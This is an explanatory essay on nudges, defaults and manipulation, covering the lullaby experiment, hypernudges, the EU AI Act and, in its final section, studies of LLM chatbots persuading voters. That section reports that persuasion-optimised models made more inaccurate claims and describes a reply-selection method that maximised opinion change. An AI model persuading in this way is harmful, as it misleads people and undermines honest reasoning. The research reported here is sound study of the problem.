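Some critics fear that people who are constantly nudged will use their judgement less and so become worse at it. Unlike gaslighting, nudges seldom attack people's trust in their own judgement. The economist Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the term "nudge" in their book *Nudge* (2008). Schmidt and Engelen (2020) report in *The ethics of nudging* that Thaler and Sunstein's definition requires a nudge to preserve people's options and leave their economic incentives largely unchanged.

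The standard example is enrolment in a savings plan. An employer can ask staff to fill in a form to join, or enrol everyone and let people fill in a form to leave. Automatic enrolment makes saving the default, the option that applies unless the person chooses another. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salaries. Default enrolment raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as promising to add 50% to whatever employees saved.

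Some participants in the debate about nudges stated the long-term worry that constant nudging erodes people's ability to decide separately from the short-term worry about single choices. Engelen and Nys find the short-term worry in the work of Luc Bovens and of Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, and the long-term worry in an essay by the sociologist Frank Furedi.

### Steering that works best unnoticed

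Hausman and Welch argued in 2010 that a policy can leave people all their options and still reduce their autonomy. They objected that a nudge pushes people towards an option by means other than rational persuasion, and so reduces their control over their own deliberation. This is a version of the single-decision claim, since a worker who stays in a savings plan out of inertia has not assessed the reasons for saving. Collins (2018), in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, credits Hausman and Welch with explaining why nudges make many people uneasy even though they preserve liberty.

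Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, argues that nudges often rely on patterns of choice that people would disown if they noticed them. Someone buying a car will often add an expensive radio, although he would never spend that much on the same radio the next day. Once somebody points this out, he usually tries to be more consistent. Bovens concludes that the first choice was not fully autonomous. But the buyer's quick correction also suggests that his capacity for judgement was intact and he had merely failed to exercise it.

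Bovens also asks whether a nudge's effect lasts after the nudge is removed. Suppose a school cafeteria puts fruit at the front of the counter, and a student who wants to eat well takes an apple. If she goes back to ice cream as soon as the cafeteria moves the fruit, Bovens would hesitate to say that she ever came to prefer apples. He allows that a few nudges could instead give her a taste for fruit that lasts after they stop.

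He then asks whether nudges increase people's capacity for self-control. He recalls the folk singer Karen Dalton, who said she sang softly because she wanted people to listen. Singing louder would attract more attention at first, but the long-term effect could be different. Similarly, a cafeteria could get students to eat well every day but do little to teach them self-control.

### Getting out of practice

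Furedi (2011), in *Defending moral autonomy against an army of nudgers*, makes the stronger claim that nudging erodes the capacity for judgement. He relies on Aristotle's *phronesis*, the ability to judge well in particular circumstances. Telling a colleague an unwelcome truth may be honest in one situation and boastful in another, and people learn the difference by making such choices themselves. Furedi therefore thinks nobody can leave this kind of judgement to an expert. He also cites Kant, who, on Furedi's reading, preferred a wrong choice made independently to a right one made on advice, because people mature by choosing.

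Furedi does not describe the psychology in detail, but his argument seems to need a sequence like this:

1. Somebody else's arrangement settles a question that a person would otherwise have considered, so she deliberates less often.
2. She gets less practice at comparing options, and fewer chances to learn from the results of her own decisions.
3. Her skill fades or never develops, and she may also lose confidence in it.
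4. She relies more on whoever arranges the options, which leaves her with even fewer occasions to deliberate.

The argument that constant nudging weakens people's ability to decide can fail because a nudge does not always replace deliberation. Without automatic enrolment, many workers would have put off the form and saved nothing, rather than compare savings plans. Schmidt and Engelen note more generally that removing a nudge often leaves people just as subject to irrelevant features of the situation as before.

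Some nudges even give people an occasion to deliberate. Furedi criticises a planned British trial that would ask people applying online for a driving licence whether they wanted to become organ donors, though he admits that it makes sense in many ways. The trial is an odd example of taking decisions away from people, because many of them would not otherwise have considered the question that day.

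The second step depends on the kind of decision. A worker who chooses her own pension at 25 may not find out until she retires whether she chose well, so she learns little from the choice. A person who plans her own meals or budget sees the results within weeks. It is therefore more plausible that nudging deprives people of useful practice in everyday decisions than in pension choices, where nudging has had its best-known success.

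Schubert (2015), in *On the ethics of public nudging*, thinks nudging hardly compromises autonomy but may, by making life too convenient, undermine what he calls agency, a person's ability to shape who she becomes over a lifetime. In his view, people who are nudged partly outsource their self-government, and they can do so willingly. A dieter who rearranges his fridge to hide the cake is nudging himself, but Schubert notes that this takes skill, including some self-control. If other people have always arranged a man's food, he may never have learned to set up his own kitchen so that he eats sensibly.

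### Trust, attention and training

The philosopher Andreas Schmidt replied in 2019 to the charge that nudges undermine rationality. Schmidt and Engelen explain that his argument uses an "ecological" view, in which the rationality of a mental shortcut depends on the person and her surroundings. A new employee who knows little about pensions, and whose employer has taken good advice, may do better accepting the default than comparing forty funds. If so, accepting it is sensible. This answers the charge that she is choosing irrationally now, but leaves open whether she will notice when her surroundings change.

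Neil Levy defended some nudges on related grounds. According to Keeling's *Autonomy, nudging and post-truth politics* (2017), Levy argued that "nudges to reason", which aim to make people more receptive to evidence, respect their autonomy. In 2019 Levy went further, arguing that nudging is itself a way of giving reasons. A default can work like this, because an employee may take it as a recommendation from someone who has studied the options.

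The AFM, the Dutch financial regulator, tried to isolate the effect of this implied advice in an experiment on pension choices. It told some participants that the preselected option had been picked at random, so they had no reason to treat it as a recommendation. Preselection still had substantial effects, in one case 17 percentage points. Levy's account therefore seems to explain part of why defaults work, while another part comes from inertia or the wish to avoid effort.

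Sunstein replies that nudges save attention for decisions that matter. If a good default spares someone an hour with pension documents, she might spend that hour thinking hard about a job offer. Engelen and Nys object that his examples of saved effort, such as well-designed door handles, are trivial, while many nudges concern health and money. They add that nudges free people to reflect on some choices only by making them reflect less on others.

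There is some evidence that people use the attention that nudges save them. *The Double Dividend of Attention-Releasing Policies* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants faced two tasks at once. Simplifying one task or supplying good defaults for it improved decisions in that task and also brought substantial benefits beyond it. This counts against the idea that a nudge simply reduces how much people think. But the benefit came while the help was in place, so the experiment does not test how well people would handle the simplified task without that help.

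The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron wrote that he wished he "could be made a better chooser" instead of having someone exploit his thoughtlessness for his own good. "Boosts" are meant to make people better choosers. Schubert defines them as interventions that help people improve their decision-making by overcoming their biases, whereas nudges use those biases or respond to them. For example, an employer could teach staff to calculate what fees cost. A fund that charges 1% a year takes about a third of a sum invested for forty years, and an employee who can calculate this can check any fund she considers later.

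Supporters of boosts say that training people is better than steering them where training works. Schmidt and Engelen agree but point out that it doesn't always work. If drivers keep crashing despite a sign warning of a dangerous curve, painting lines that make them slow down is better than leaving them to practise.

### When a company sets the default

Most of these defences assume that the person who sets the default means well, but a company that preselects an expensive insurance policy usually does so to make money. The UK government's *research into potentially harmful online choice architecture* found 412 defaults across 558 retail and service websites and apps. Nearly half of the sites had at least one, as did 69% of those in retail. Many were harmless or useful, since shipping and delivery options were among the most common.

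Schmidt and Engelen use such commercial practices to defend public nudges. They argue that people often have to choose between different kinds of deliberate influence, because companies will go on arranging options even if governments stop. This is a fair reply to Furedi, whose essay is mainly about the state, but it does not justify the companies' practices.

Schmidt's defence applies to commercial defaults only if they are worth following. On an ecological view, accepting pre-ticked boxes is a poor rule in a shop that profits from careless customers. Levy's account has a similar limit, because a seller's choice of default is weak evidence that the option is good for the buyer. Customers don't benefit from saving attention if they overpay as a result, or if they have to use that attention to look for traps.

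People seem to consider the interests of whoever sets a default. Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2025) ran two laboratory experiments and found that participants' willingness to accept a default depended on how closely the setter's interests matched their own. But participants were more likely to follow a default than to accept equally informative advice. A customer who would question a salesman's recommendation might therefore accept the same option if it were already ticked on the salesman's website.

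Of these replies, only boosts work equally well against a seller. An employee who has learned to calculate fees can apply that skill to her employer's pension plan or a bank's savings account. An earlier version of *Incentives and Information as Driving Forces of Default Effects*, by Altmann and colleagues, cites a study in which defaults had no effect on environmental economists deciding whether to offset carbon emissions. This is only one study of an unusual group, but it fits the view that people who know a subject well need defaults less.

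### The lullaby experiment

De Haan and Linde (2018), in *'Good Nudge Lullaby'*, tested whether helpful defaults make people choose worse later. The Norwegian School of Economics (NHH) article *Default options can lead to poorer choices* (2017) describes the design. In each round, participants chose among six options, and the best one was hard to find. For 25 rounds, one group received the best option as the default, while a control group received a random default. Both groups then faced random defaults.

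If all six options are equally likely to become the default, a random default is the best option only one time in six. Even so, the control group chose the default more often than the other options. The group with good defaults chose the default almost every time in the first stage, which was the right choice.

When the defaults became random, these participants quickly noticed the change, and many stopped following the defaults. But as a group they still followed them more often than the control group did, and made worse choices. *Nudge lullaby* (2011), an early report on the project, found worse performance even after adjusting for a measure of effort, so laziness alone probably doesn't explain the result. The effect was significant for men but not for women. This doesn't establish that the sexes differ, because an effect can miss significance in one half of a sample by chance.

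Reasonable trust could explain part of the result. Suppose that after 25 good defaults a participant thinks there is a 5% chance that the rule has changed. She glances at each new default, and a bad one looks wrong to her 60% of the time, while the best option looks wrong 20% of the time. If the defaults are now random, about 53% will look wrong, compared with 20% if nothing has changed. On these invented figures, she would need to see three suspicious defaults in a row before she should think it as likely as not that the rule has changed. Until then, she would follow some bad defaults without reasoning badly.

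If slow learning fully explained the difference between the groups, that difference should disappear over the rounds. De Haan thinks that participants also made an error, finding choices more attractive because they had made them before. This would be closer to a bad habit than to sensible trust, though a participant with the habit might still be as good as ever at comparing the six options when she tried.

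Another possible explanation, and the one Furedi's argument depends on, is lost practice. The control group had to look for the best option themselves for 25 rounds, while the other group could simply accept it. Researchers could separate practice from habit by giving both groups a final set of rounds with no default. If the group used to good defaults still chose worse, they would have fallen behind in the skill itself. Even then, they might have failed to learn a skill the control group had just acquired, rather than lost one they already had.

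The difference between the groups could also come partly from extra caution in the control group, whose participants had seen 25 random defaults and had good reason to become wary of them. A third group that began with no defaults would show how much of the difference came from each group.

### Later experiments on trust and habit

Several other experiments, with different designs, help to decide between these explanations. *Three Essays in Behavioural and Experimental Economics* (2022) compared four ways of setting defaults for choices between lotteries. The default was either random or based on the participant's own past choices, other people's choices or an expert's selection. Participants favoured the default under every rule except the random one, as we would expect if they treated defaults as information. But the AFM's participants were influenced by defaults they knew were random.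 Perhaps people are more likely to accept a default when the decision is confusing, as pension decisions are.

*The impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults* (Roth, Waldman and Erev, 2024) reports two online studies, with 180 and 165 participants, of how people responded to a recommended default over 100 trials. The default was always the better option overall. With experience, people came to accept defaults that benefited them every time but turned against those that usually left them worse off. This suggests that results influence whether people keep following defaults. But feedback does not always improve their judgement, because it can lead them to reject a good option whose benefits are rare, such as insurance.

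*Defaults* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants drew on a shared resource, with a default that the researchers removed after five rounds. The participants' behaviour then showed no statistically significant difference from a control group's. Five rounds may be too few to form a habit, and how much people take from a common pool does not measure how well they judge. Studies of healthy eating, summarised in Wageningen University's *Nudging for impact*, found that nudges can still affect behaviour after they are removed, though this depends greatly on the nudge and the setting.

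Lasting effects can also be good. In Afghanistan, Blumenstock and colleagues found that default enrolment changed employees' attitudes to saving and made them more likely to actively decide to save. This resembles Bovens's student who acquires a taste for fruit. The employees may not have become better at judging savings plans, but the default evidently did not stop them from deciding for themselves.

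De Haan and Linde's result is therefore better evidence for a habit of following defaults than for a general loss of judgement. It meets only part of the test for erosion, because the later tasks were like the earlier ones and still had defaults. A manipulator could still exploit the habit, and de Haan and Linde suggest that it helps explain some marketing practices. For example, a travel website could preselect the cheapest suitable fare for years, until its customers stopped checking, and then start preselecting a more expensive one. Its customers might then overpay on that website even if they could compare fares as well as ever on another.

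## 2014 to 2024: from one message for everyone to messages that adapt to each person

From 2014 onwards, legal scholars and philosophers tried to work out what difference it makes when an influence can vary from person to person and from minute to minute. A travel website, for example, can preselect the cheapest flight for one customer and, for another, the flight she nearly bought last week, and it can change either offer if the customer hesitates. Packard's advertisers, by contrast, had to guess what a whole audience secretly wanted, and a cafeteria has to put the fruit in the same place for every student.

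### Selling through a screen

In 1999 the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar used the term "market manipulation" to describe how companies exploit common weaknesses in consumers' thinking. For example, a price of $9.99 seems closer to $9 than to $10. Calo (2014), in *Digital Market Manipulation*, described this as nudging for profit, and thought regulators had given it little attention because it usually cost each consumer only a little.

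Calo expected that to change as people shopped more through devices that someone else had designed. A website can record what a customer looked at and almost bought. The company controls everything she sees there and can send her an offer whenever it chooses, whereas a shop has to wait for her to walk in.

Most targeted advertising at the time matched people with products they were likely to want. Calo discussed newer research on "persuasion profiling", which matches people with the kind of appeal that works on them. A customer who tends to follow the crowd sees toothpaste described as a best-seller, while one who hates to miss out reads that supplies are limited. Psychologists had spent decades identifying a few dozen biases, but software that compares millions of purchases could find thousands of smaller ones, and a company could use them without knowing why they work. In Calo's imaginary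 example, people pay more for silver jewellery after a power cut, and a jeweller can profit from that.

Calo also imagined a doughnut shop that texts a dieter when he is least able to resist. He relied partly on the doubtful theory of ego depletion, but his argument requires only that people are easier to influence at some times than at others, such as when they shop for food while hungry.

Calo feared that companies would try to make every consumer as vulnerable as possible at the moment of purchase. His claim is about single decisions, since he allowed that the same consumer might act sensibly most of the time and be vulnerable only briefly. He also acknowledged that the technology can help consumers, for instance by letting them scan a product in a shop and compare its price elsewhere. Vladeck (2014) found most of Calo's argument persuasive, but replied that other factors might reduce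 some of the risks and that regulators might already have the power to deal with some of the worst abuses.

### From speed humps to satellite navigation

Yeung's *‘Hypernudge’* (2016) compares two ways of steering drivers. A speed hump slows everyone down, including an ambulance responding to an emergency. Google Maps suggests a route, and if the driver ignores it, the software calculates another based on the car's new position and current traffic. Neither forces the driver to do anything. Yeung calls the adaptive kind a hypernudge because it keeps rearranging a person's options in response to her behaviour, other people's behaviour and changes in her surroundings. It can also work on a much larger scale, since one change to Facebook's software can affect millions of people at once.

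Yeung's main commercial example is Facebook's News Feed. The average user had access to about 1,500 posts a day but looked at only 300, so Facebook's ranking largely determined which ones she saw. Facebook showed more photographs to users who clicked on more of them.

The comparison with Google Maps overlooks an important difference in who sets the goal. The driver chooses her own destination, and the software adapts to help her get there. Facebook chose the goal for its feed, and the company earns more from advertising when people stay longer. A navigation app would resemble the feed if it sent drivers on a detour past a petrol station that had paid for the traffic. Adapting to a person, as a good tutor does all the time, is therefore not manipulative in itself.

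Yeung warned that such techniques, if unrestrained, might "seriously erode our capacity for democratic participation". Her warning goes well beyond Calo's claim about moments of weakness. But her evidence is about what companies can show people and hide from them, so it supports the conditions claim better than the erosion claim.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she is unaware of it and could not easily notice it by trying to work out what was affecting her. A doctor who advertises on a health website does not manipulate anyone in this sense, but a psychiatrist would if his advertisements appeared only to people whom software had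 flagged as possibly depressed, and only at the times of day when they probably felt worst.

Susser and colleagues argue that hidden influence harms autonomy because it can lead people to pursue ends they have not chosen, or to act for reasons that are not really their own. They think that even well-meant manipulation does this harm, although its benefits may sometimes outweigh it. This argument concerns particular decisions, but they also warn that "losing the ability to look out for ourselves" is unlikely to make people better off. Their examples show someone being prevented from using that ability rather than losing it.

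We can test the claim that manipulation must be hidden by imagining a company that discloses its targeting. Suppose Farah searches for a loan twice after midnight and sees an advertisement labelled "You are seeing this because people who look for loans at night often accept higher rates." She reads the label, thinks of the rent due in the morning, and takes the loan. If manipulation must be hidden, the lender has not manipulated her, even though it chose that moment because she would be desperate.

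Susser and colleagues could reply that the lender has exploited Farah without manipulating her. That reply is reasonable, because borrowing at a high rate may be her best option if she would otherwise lose her home. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* gives an example that is harder to explain this way. Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, is about to turn 30 and has no plans to have children. She sees more and more advertisements for baby products, knows exactly why, and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision.

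Zaire knows about targeting in general but cannot observe how a particular picture of a baby affects her. Few people can observe how any of their feelings arise. One could argue that this makes part of the influence hidden, but then nearly every emotional appeal would be hidden, including the nagging that Gretel could hardly fail to notice.

Klenk also objects that the requirement makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. On this view, if a buyer sees through a car salesman's flattery, the salesman has not manipulated him, so the natural remedy seems to be educating buyers instead of restraining salesmen. Susser and colleagues can partly answer this, because they distinguish attempted from successful manipulation and can still condemn the attempt. But this does not help with Zaire, who is influenced despite knowing what the advertisers are doing.

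Disclosure is still worth having, because a person who knows about an influence has a chance to resist it. Yeung suggests that a cafeteria could put up a sign explaining that it displays healthier food more prominently to help customers choose it, which might make the arrangement acceptable but also less effective. Yeung also considers what would happen if Facebook favoured certain political candidates. A notice that it runs its feed for commercial success would not be enough, because users would not learn what it was leaving out. A notice that openly disclosed the favouritism might count as asking for consent, but most people would never read it. Yeung cites an estimate that reading all the privacy policies a person encounters would take 244 hours a year.

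### One-way, personalised and interactive influence

A television commercial, a targeted advertisement and a conversation with a chatbot differ in at least five ways that matter for autonomous judgement.

| | One-way message to everyone | Personalised message | Interactive exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the sender know about the person? | Only what is true of the audience in general | Her past behaviour, and guesses based on it | What she says during the exchange, and sometimes her past behaviour |
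| Does the influence adjust to her replies? | No | Sometimes, between one message and the next | Yes, during the exchange |
| Can other people see and criticise the same message? | Yes | Seldom, unless the sender publishes it | Hardly ever, because each exchange is different |
| Can she answer back? | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Does the source seem to be a seller or an adviser? | Usually a seller | Often unclear | Often an adviser |

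The columns can overlap. A shop assistant can interact with a new customer but knows little about her at first, while a chatbot may start with years of records about her. Calo acknowledges that sellers have always learned what their customers are like. But one company can now do this with millions of people at once and record what worked on each of them.

The first difference is easy to exaggerate, because companies profit from appearing to know a lot about people. Dichter and Vicary also had reasons to boast about their methods. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica claimed in 2016 that it could match advertisements to voters' personalities. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal documents in which Facebook described detecting when teenagers felt "worthless" or similar. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements. Neither the consultancy's claim nor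 the newspaper's report shows that anyone's judgement changed. The effect of personal information on persuasion has to be measured, and researchers have since done this with chatbots.

The loss of a shared message gives stronger support to the conditions claim. An opponent or a journalist can correct a false claim about pensions that every voter sees, but may never find out about one shown only to 4,000 anxious pensioners. Susser and colleagues connect this to the writer Eli Pariser's warning that personalised news leaves people with fewer experiences in common. Platforms can reduce the problem by publishing all the advertisements they carry, but publishing private conversations would expose the people who took part.

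Being able to answer back may well help a person judge for herself. When a pension plan is sold in conversation rather than on a poster, she can ask about fees, object to the answer and request the best argument against the plan. But her replies also give the seller useful information. If she says the plan is too expensive, an honest adviser might suggest a cheaper one, while a manipulative adviser might stop mentioning the price and start talking about her children. Whether interaction exposes bad reasons or helps a manipulator find better-disguised ones depends mainly on what the other party is trying to achieve.

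The distinction between a seller and an adviser matters because people can use what they know about sales tactics only when they realise that someone is selling. Some online advertisements look like ordinary posts, and an offer may interrupt a chat with friends. American regulators faced a similar problem with door-to-door salesmen, who arrive before customers have had time to become sceptical, and in 1972 they gave buyers a cooling-off period. Calo points out that companies can now reach people unannounced at any time through their phones.

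### What adaptation adds

An invented example shows how much a company might gain by adapting its messages. An energy company wants its customers to move to a tariff that is worse for most of them. Of its customers, 60% are type A, who hate to miss an offer, and 40% are type B, who like to do what their neighbours do. A message that fits the customer's type succeeds 10% of the time, and one that doesn't fit succeeds 2% of the time. The company can send each customer two messages, and rejecting the first does not affect the customer's response to the second.

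- **The same message for everyone.** The company sends the type A message twice. The chance that at least one try succeeds is 1 − 0.90² = 19% for type A and 1 − 0.98² = 3.96% for type B. Overall, the company wins over 0.6 × 19% + 0.4 × 3.96% = 13.0% of customers.
- **Learning from the first reply.** Everyone receives the type A message first, but each customer's reply reveals her type, and the second message fits. For type A the chance is still 19%, while for type B it rises to 1 − 0.98 × 0.90 = 11.8%. The overall figure is 16.1%.
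- **Knowing the type beforehand.** Both messages fit every customer, so the company wins over 19.0% of each type and of customers as a whole.

Out of 1,000 customers, the company persuades about 130 if it sends everyone the same message, 161 if it learns from their replies and 190 if it already knows their types. All the additional customers persuaded are type B. These gains depend on identifying each customer's type correctly. If the first reply revealed the right type only 80% of the time, the 161 would fall to 146, and below about 58% the company would persuade more people by sending everyone the type A message.

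These figures measure influence, not lost ability. In all three versions, a type B customer has a 10% chance of accepting a message that fits her and a 2% chance of accepting one that does not, so she is no easier to persuade at the end than at the beginning. The company succeeds more often only because more customers receive a message that fits them.

The calculation would also be the same if the messages were honest. A doctor who learns that one patient worries about side effects and another about cost can explain a treatment better to both, and each may be more likely to accept it. To detect a loss of ability, researchers would instead have to test how well customers compared unfamiliar tariffs on their own.

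### Methods that nobody chose

In the energy example, the company knows what it is doing. A company can also end up using manipulative methods without anyone having decided to. Suppose that the makers of a meditation app want more people to open it each day, and they set up software that works like this:

1. It sends different reminders to randomly chosen users.
2. It records how many people open the app after each reminder.
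3. It sends the successful reminders more often, especially to users who resemble those who responded.
4. It tries new reminders similar to the successful ones, and the process starts again.

When a reminder reads "Your session is ready", 400 out of 10,000 people open the app. When it reads "You promised yourself you wouldn't give up again", 600 do, so the software will send that version more often. The software records only how many people open the app, not whether those 600 felt guilty or grateful. Staff who check only the daily total will conclude that the reminders are working.

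The same process can also select honest methods. If a clear description of the day's session attracted the most people, the software would send that instead. It sends whatever raises the number, and guilt, fear and anger often attract attention. Susser and colleagues mention that Uber reminded drivers who tried to leave its app how close they were to an earnings target. Designers may have planned that message, but software that tested different messages could also have found it.

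The period over which a company measures success may also matter. Software that counts only the next click cannot favour a change in users that takes a year to appear. If it counts the total time people spend over a year, it could favour whatever turns visits into a habit, including messages that discourage users from looking elsewhere. This is one way a system might weaken people's judgement without anyone intending it. But the system might equally keep people coming back by being useful, so a rise in use is not evidence that their judgement has weakened.

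### Manipulation without a manipulator

Philosophers disagree about whether the guilt-inducing reminder counts as manipulation if nobody intended it to make people feel guilty. Marcia Baron, for example, holds that manipulation requires both an intention to get someone to do something and too little concern for that person as an agent. On this view, software cannot manipulate anyone if it has no intentions. Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022) collects several alternatives.

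In one chapter, Jessica Pepp and three co-authors suggest that manipulation need not be intended, but that a feature or action can be manipulative only if it exists partly because it tends to influence people in the relevant way. In their example, a superstitious woman is frightened by a streak of mud that she mistakes for a crack in the pavement. The mud has not manipulated her, because its power to frighten people does not explain why it is there. The app's reminder is different, since the software keeps sending it because it works. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* similarly limits its discussion to influence that is not accidental.

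This condition cannot be a full definition, since comedians also meet it when they repeat a joke because it makes people laugh. It has to be combined with an account of what makes an influence manipulative, such as the idea that it leads people to respond badly to reasons. Pepp and colleagues do not insist that their proposal matches what people now mean by "manipulation". They favour it mainly because it would help to identify systems that regularly influence people in harmful ways, without requiring regulators to prove what anyone was thinking.

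In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons to that person. Klenk's *Rethinking Manipulation* replaces "carelessness" with "indifference", because "carelessness" suggests laziness and many manipulators plan very carefully. The meditation software seems to fit this description, since it selects reminders only by how well they work.

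But Klenk's definition requires the manipulator to have an aim, and it is debatable whether software has one. The definition is also broad enough to include a father who gets a toddler into the bath by pretending it is a pirate ship. Klenk accepts this, because on his account manipulation is not always wrong. So calling the app manipulative in this sense does not show that it has harmed anyone.

Sven Nyholm, in another chapter of the collection, thinks that machines lack the moral agency that full manipulation requires, but argues that they can behave in manipulation-like ways and work with people in collaborations that manipulate others. This view has the advantage of keeping attention on the company, whose staff chose the number of visits as their measure of success and decide whether the software keeps running. If a manager reads fifty complaints that the reminder makes people feel guilty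 and leaves it in place, she can no longer excuse it by saying that nobody intended it.

As with Hansel's sulking, the manipulator's intention matters for deciding who is responsible, but much less for deciding whether the reminder damages anyone's judgement.

### Two kinds of legal protection

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some forms of manipulation by AI systems. It covers subliminal techniques, of the kind Vicary claimed to have, and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. The ban applies if these techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also lead someone to take a decision she would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate rule bans the harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities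 due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2025, and the maximum fine for breaking them is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act's preamble says that people may be aware of a technique and still be unable to resist it, so the ban could protect Zaire as well as someone who had not noticed the technique. The words "or effect" mean that the ban can apply even if a company did not intend to distort anyone's behaviour. The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, but the European Commission, in non-binding guidelines, interprets the ban as also covering manipulative techniques that a system has learned without anyone intending it.

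Article 5 mentions an ability but protects it only in connection with a particular decision, so it is closest to the single-decision claim. The preamble recognises harm that builds up over time, but a person whose judgement had slowly weakened would still have to identify a harmful decision that the system had caused her to make.

The requirement of significant harm also limits the ban. In the energy example, the company's tests could show that knowing customers' types persuaded about 60 more people in every 1,000, but not which people. If each of them lost €40 a year, a regulator would have to argue that this harm was significant, perhaps by pointing to how many customers the company had. Under the guidelines, personalised advertising is also not manipulative in itself.

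Sunstein, who helped to popularise nudges, proposes a moral right not to be manipulated in his book *Manipulation* (2025). The right rests on respect for people's capacity to reflect and deliberate, and a manipulator can violate it without causing significant harm. But Sunstein thinks a general legal right would be too vague and forbid too much, so he recommends that the law begin with particular practices that take people's money or time without their real consent.

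A free trial that turns into a €5 monthly subscription, with the price hidden in small print, would be an easy case for Sunstein. Article 5 would probably not apply, because the loss is small and the trick need not involve AI. Regulating such practices first may also avoid some of the problems Vladeck raised, since he feared that some of the restrictions Calo considered would violate the US Constitution's protection of free speech. A rule that customers must clearly agree to a charge interferes with speech much less than a rule about who may be told that supplies are limited.

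## 2024 onwards: chatbots that argue for a position

Calo and Yeung had to predict the effects of adaptive persuasion, but researchers can now measure them. They instruct a chatbot to argue for one side of a question, randomly assign people to talk to it, and record how much their opinions change. The chatbots run on large language models, which have learned from vast amounts of text to compose their own replies. Most of these experiments measure whether a conversation changed what people believed or chose, and few offer evidence about how well people judged afterwards.

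### Persuading voters

Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 citizens and matched each with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the chatbot had instructions to be respectful and factual, and participants knew it would try to persuade them.

After three rounds of messages, likely Trump voters had moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a scale from 0 to 100. Likely Harris voters moved less. A co-author quoted in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* gives their shift as 2.3 points, while *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) gives it as 1.51. These figures are average changes in how strongly people preferred a candidate, not the percentage who changed sides. The shift towards Harris was about four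 times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. In Canada and Poland, similar chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that roughly a third of the effect remained a month later.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) collected 76,977 responses from British adults on 707 political issues, using 19 language models. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message, while others talked to the model that had written it. This tests the effect of conversation more directly than comparing a chatbot with advertisements from earlier elections. Reading a message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by about 7 points relative to a control group, and talking to the model moved them by about 10. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's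 effect remained.

Conversations also gave people more time with the argument. They lasted nine minutes on average, while most people can read 200 words in about one minute. A longer essay might therefore close part of the gap.

Other studies have found less difference between conversations and static messages. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found that written messages from a language model could change attitudes without any conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reported two American studies in which neither interactive nor customised messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Sample size may explain some of the disagreement, because an experiment needs a great many participants to detect a difference of three points.

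### More facts, and more mistakes

Both political studies found that chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them facts, or claims that sounded like facts. When Lin and colleagues prevented the chatbot from citing facts, its effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies, including storytelling and moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's values. Providing a lot of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers just told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing did worse than that basic instruction.

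Offering someone evidence is rational persuasion if she can assess it, and these participants seem to have responded more to evidence than to emotional appeals. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to focus on facts, compared with 78% otherwise. David Rand, a senior author of both political studies, suspects that a chatbot pushed to keep producing facts eventually runs out of true ones.

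Part of the British project resembled the meditation app whose software learned to make users feel guilty. For each turn, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, predicted which reply would change the person's opinion most, and the system sent that one. With freely available models, this method increased the change in opinion by 2.3 points. It also led to more factual claims, a slightly smaller share of which were accurate, although the models had not been told to be inaccurate.

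Being false does not seem to have made claims more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people. The inaccuracy was probably a by-product of making so many claims.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot using the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had initially disagreed. Such a chatbot made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30%, or six or seven, were inaccurate, compared with about one in an average conversation. Few people could check that many claims while they were talking, and participants had little reason to try. Those who accepted the claims may have reasoned quite well from bad information.

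### How much personal information helps

The invented energy company gained from knowing its customers' types only because those types responded very differently to the same message. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, note that researchers have disputed whether people differ this much, although most scholars accept that targeted messages can work. They add that the cost of profiling people and writing to each group used to limit targeting, and that language models may remove this limit.

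The measured gains from personalisation are mixed so far. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods. The simplest gave the model the participant's initial opinion and their explanation of it, while the others also used facts such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. By contrast, Sandra Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones, as reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026).

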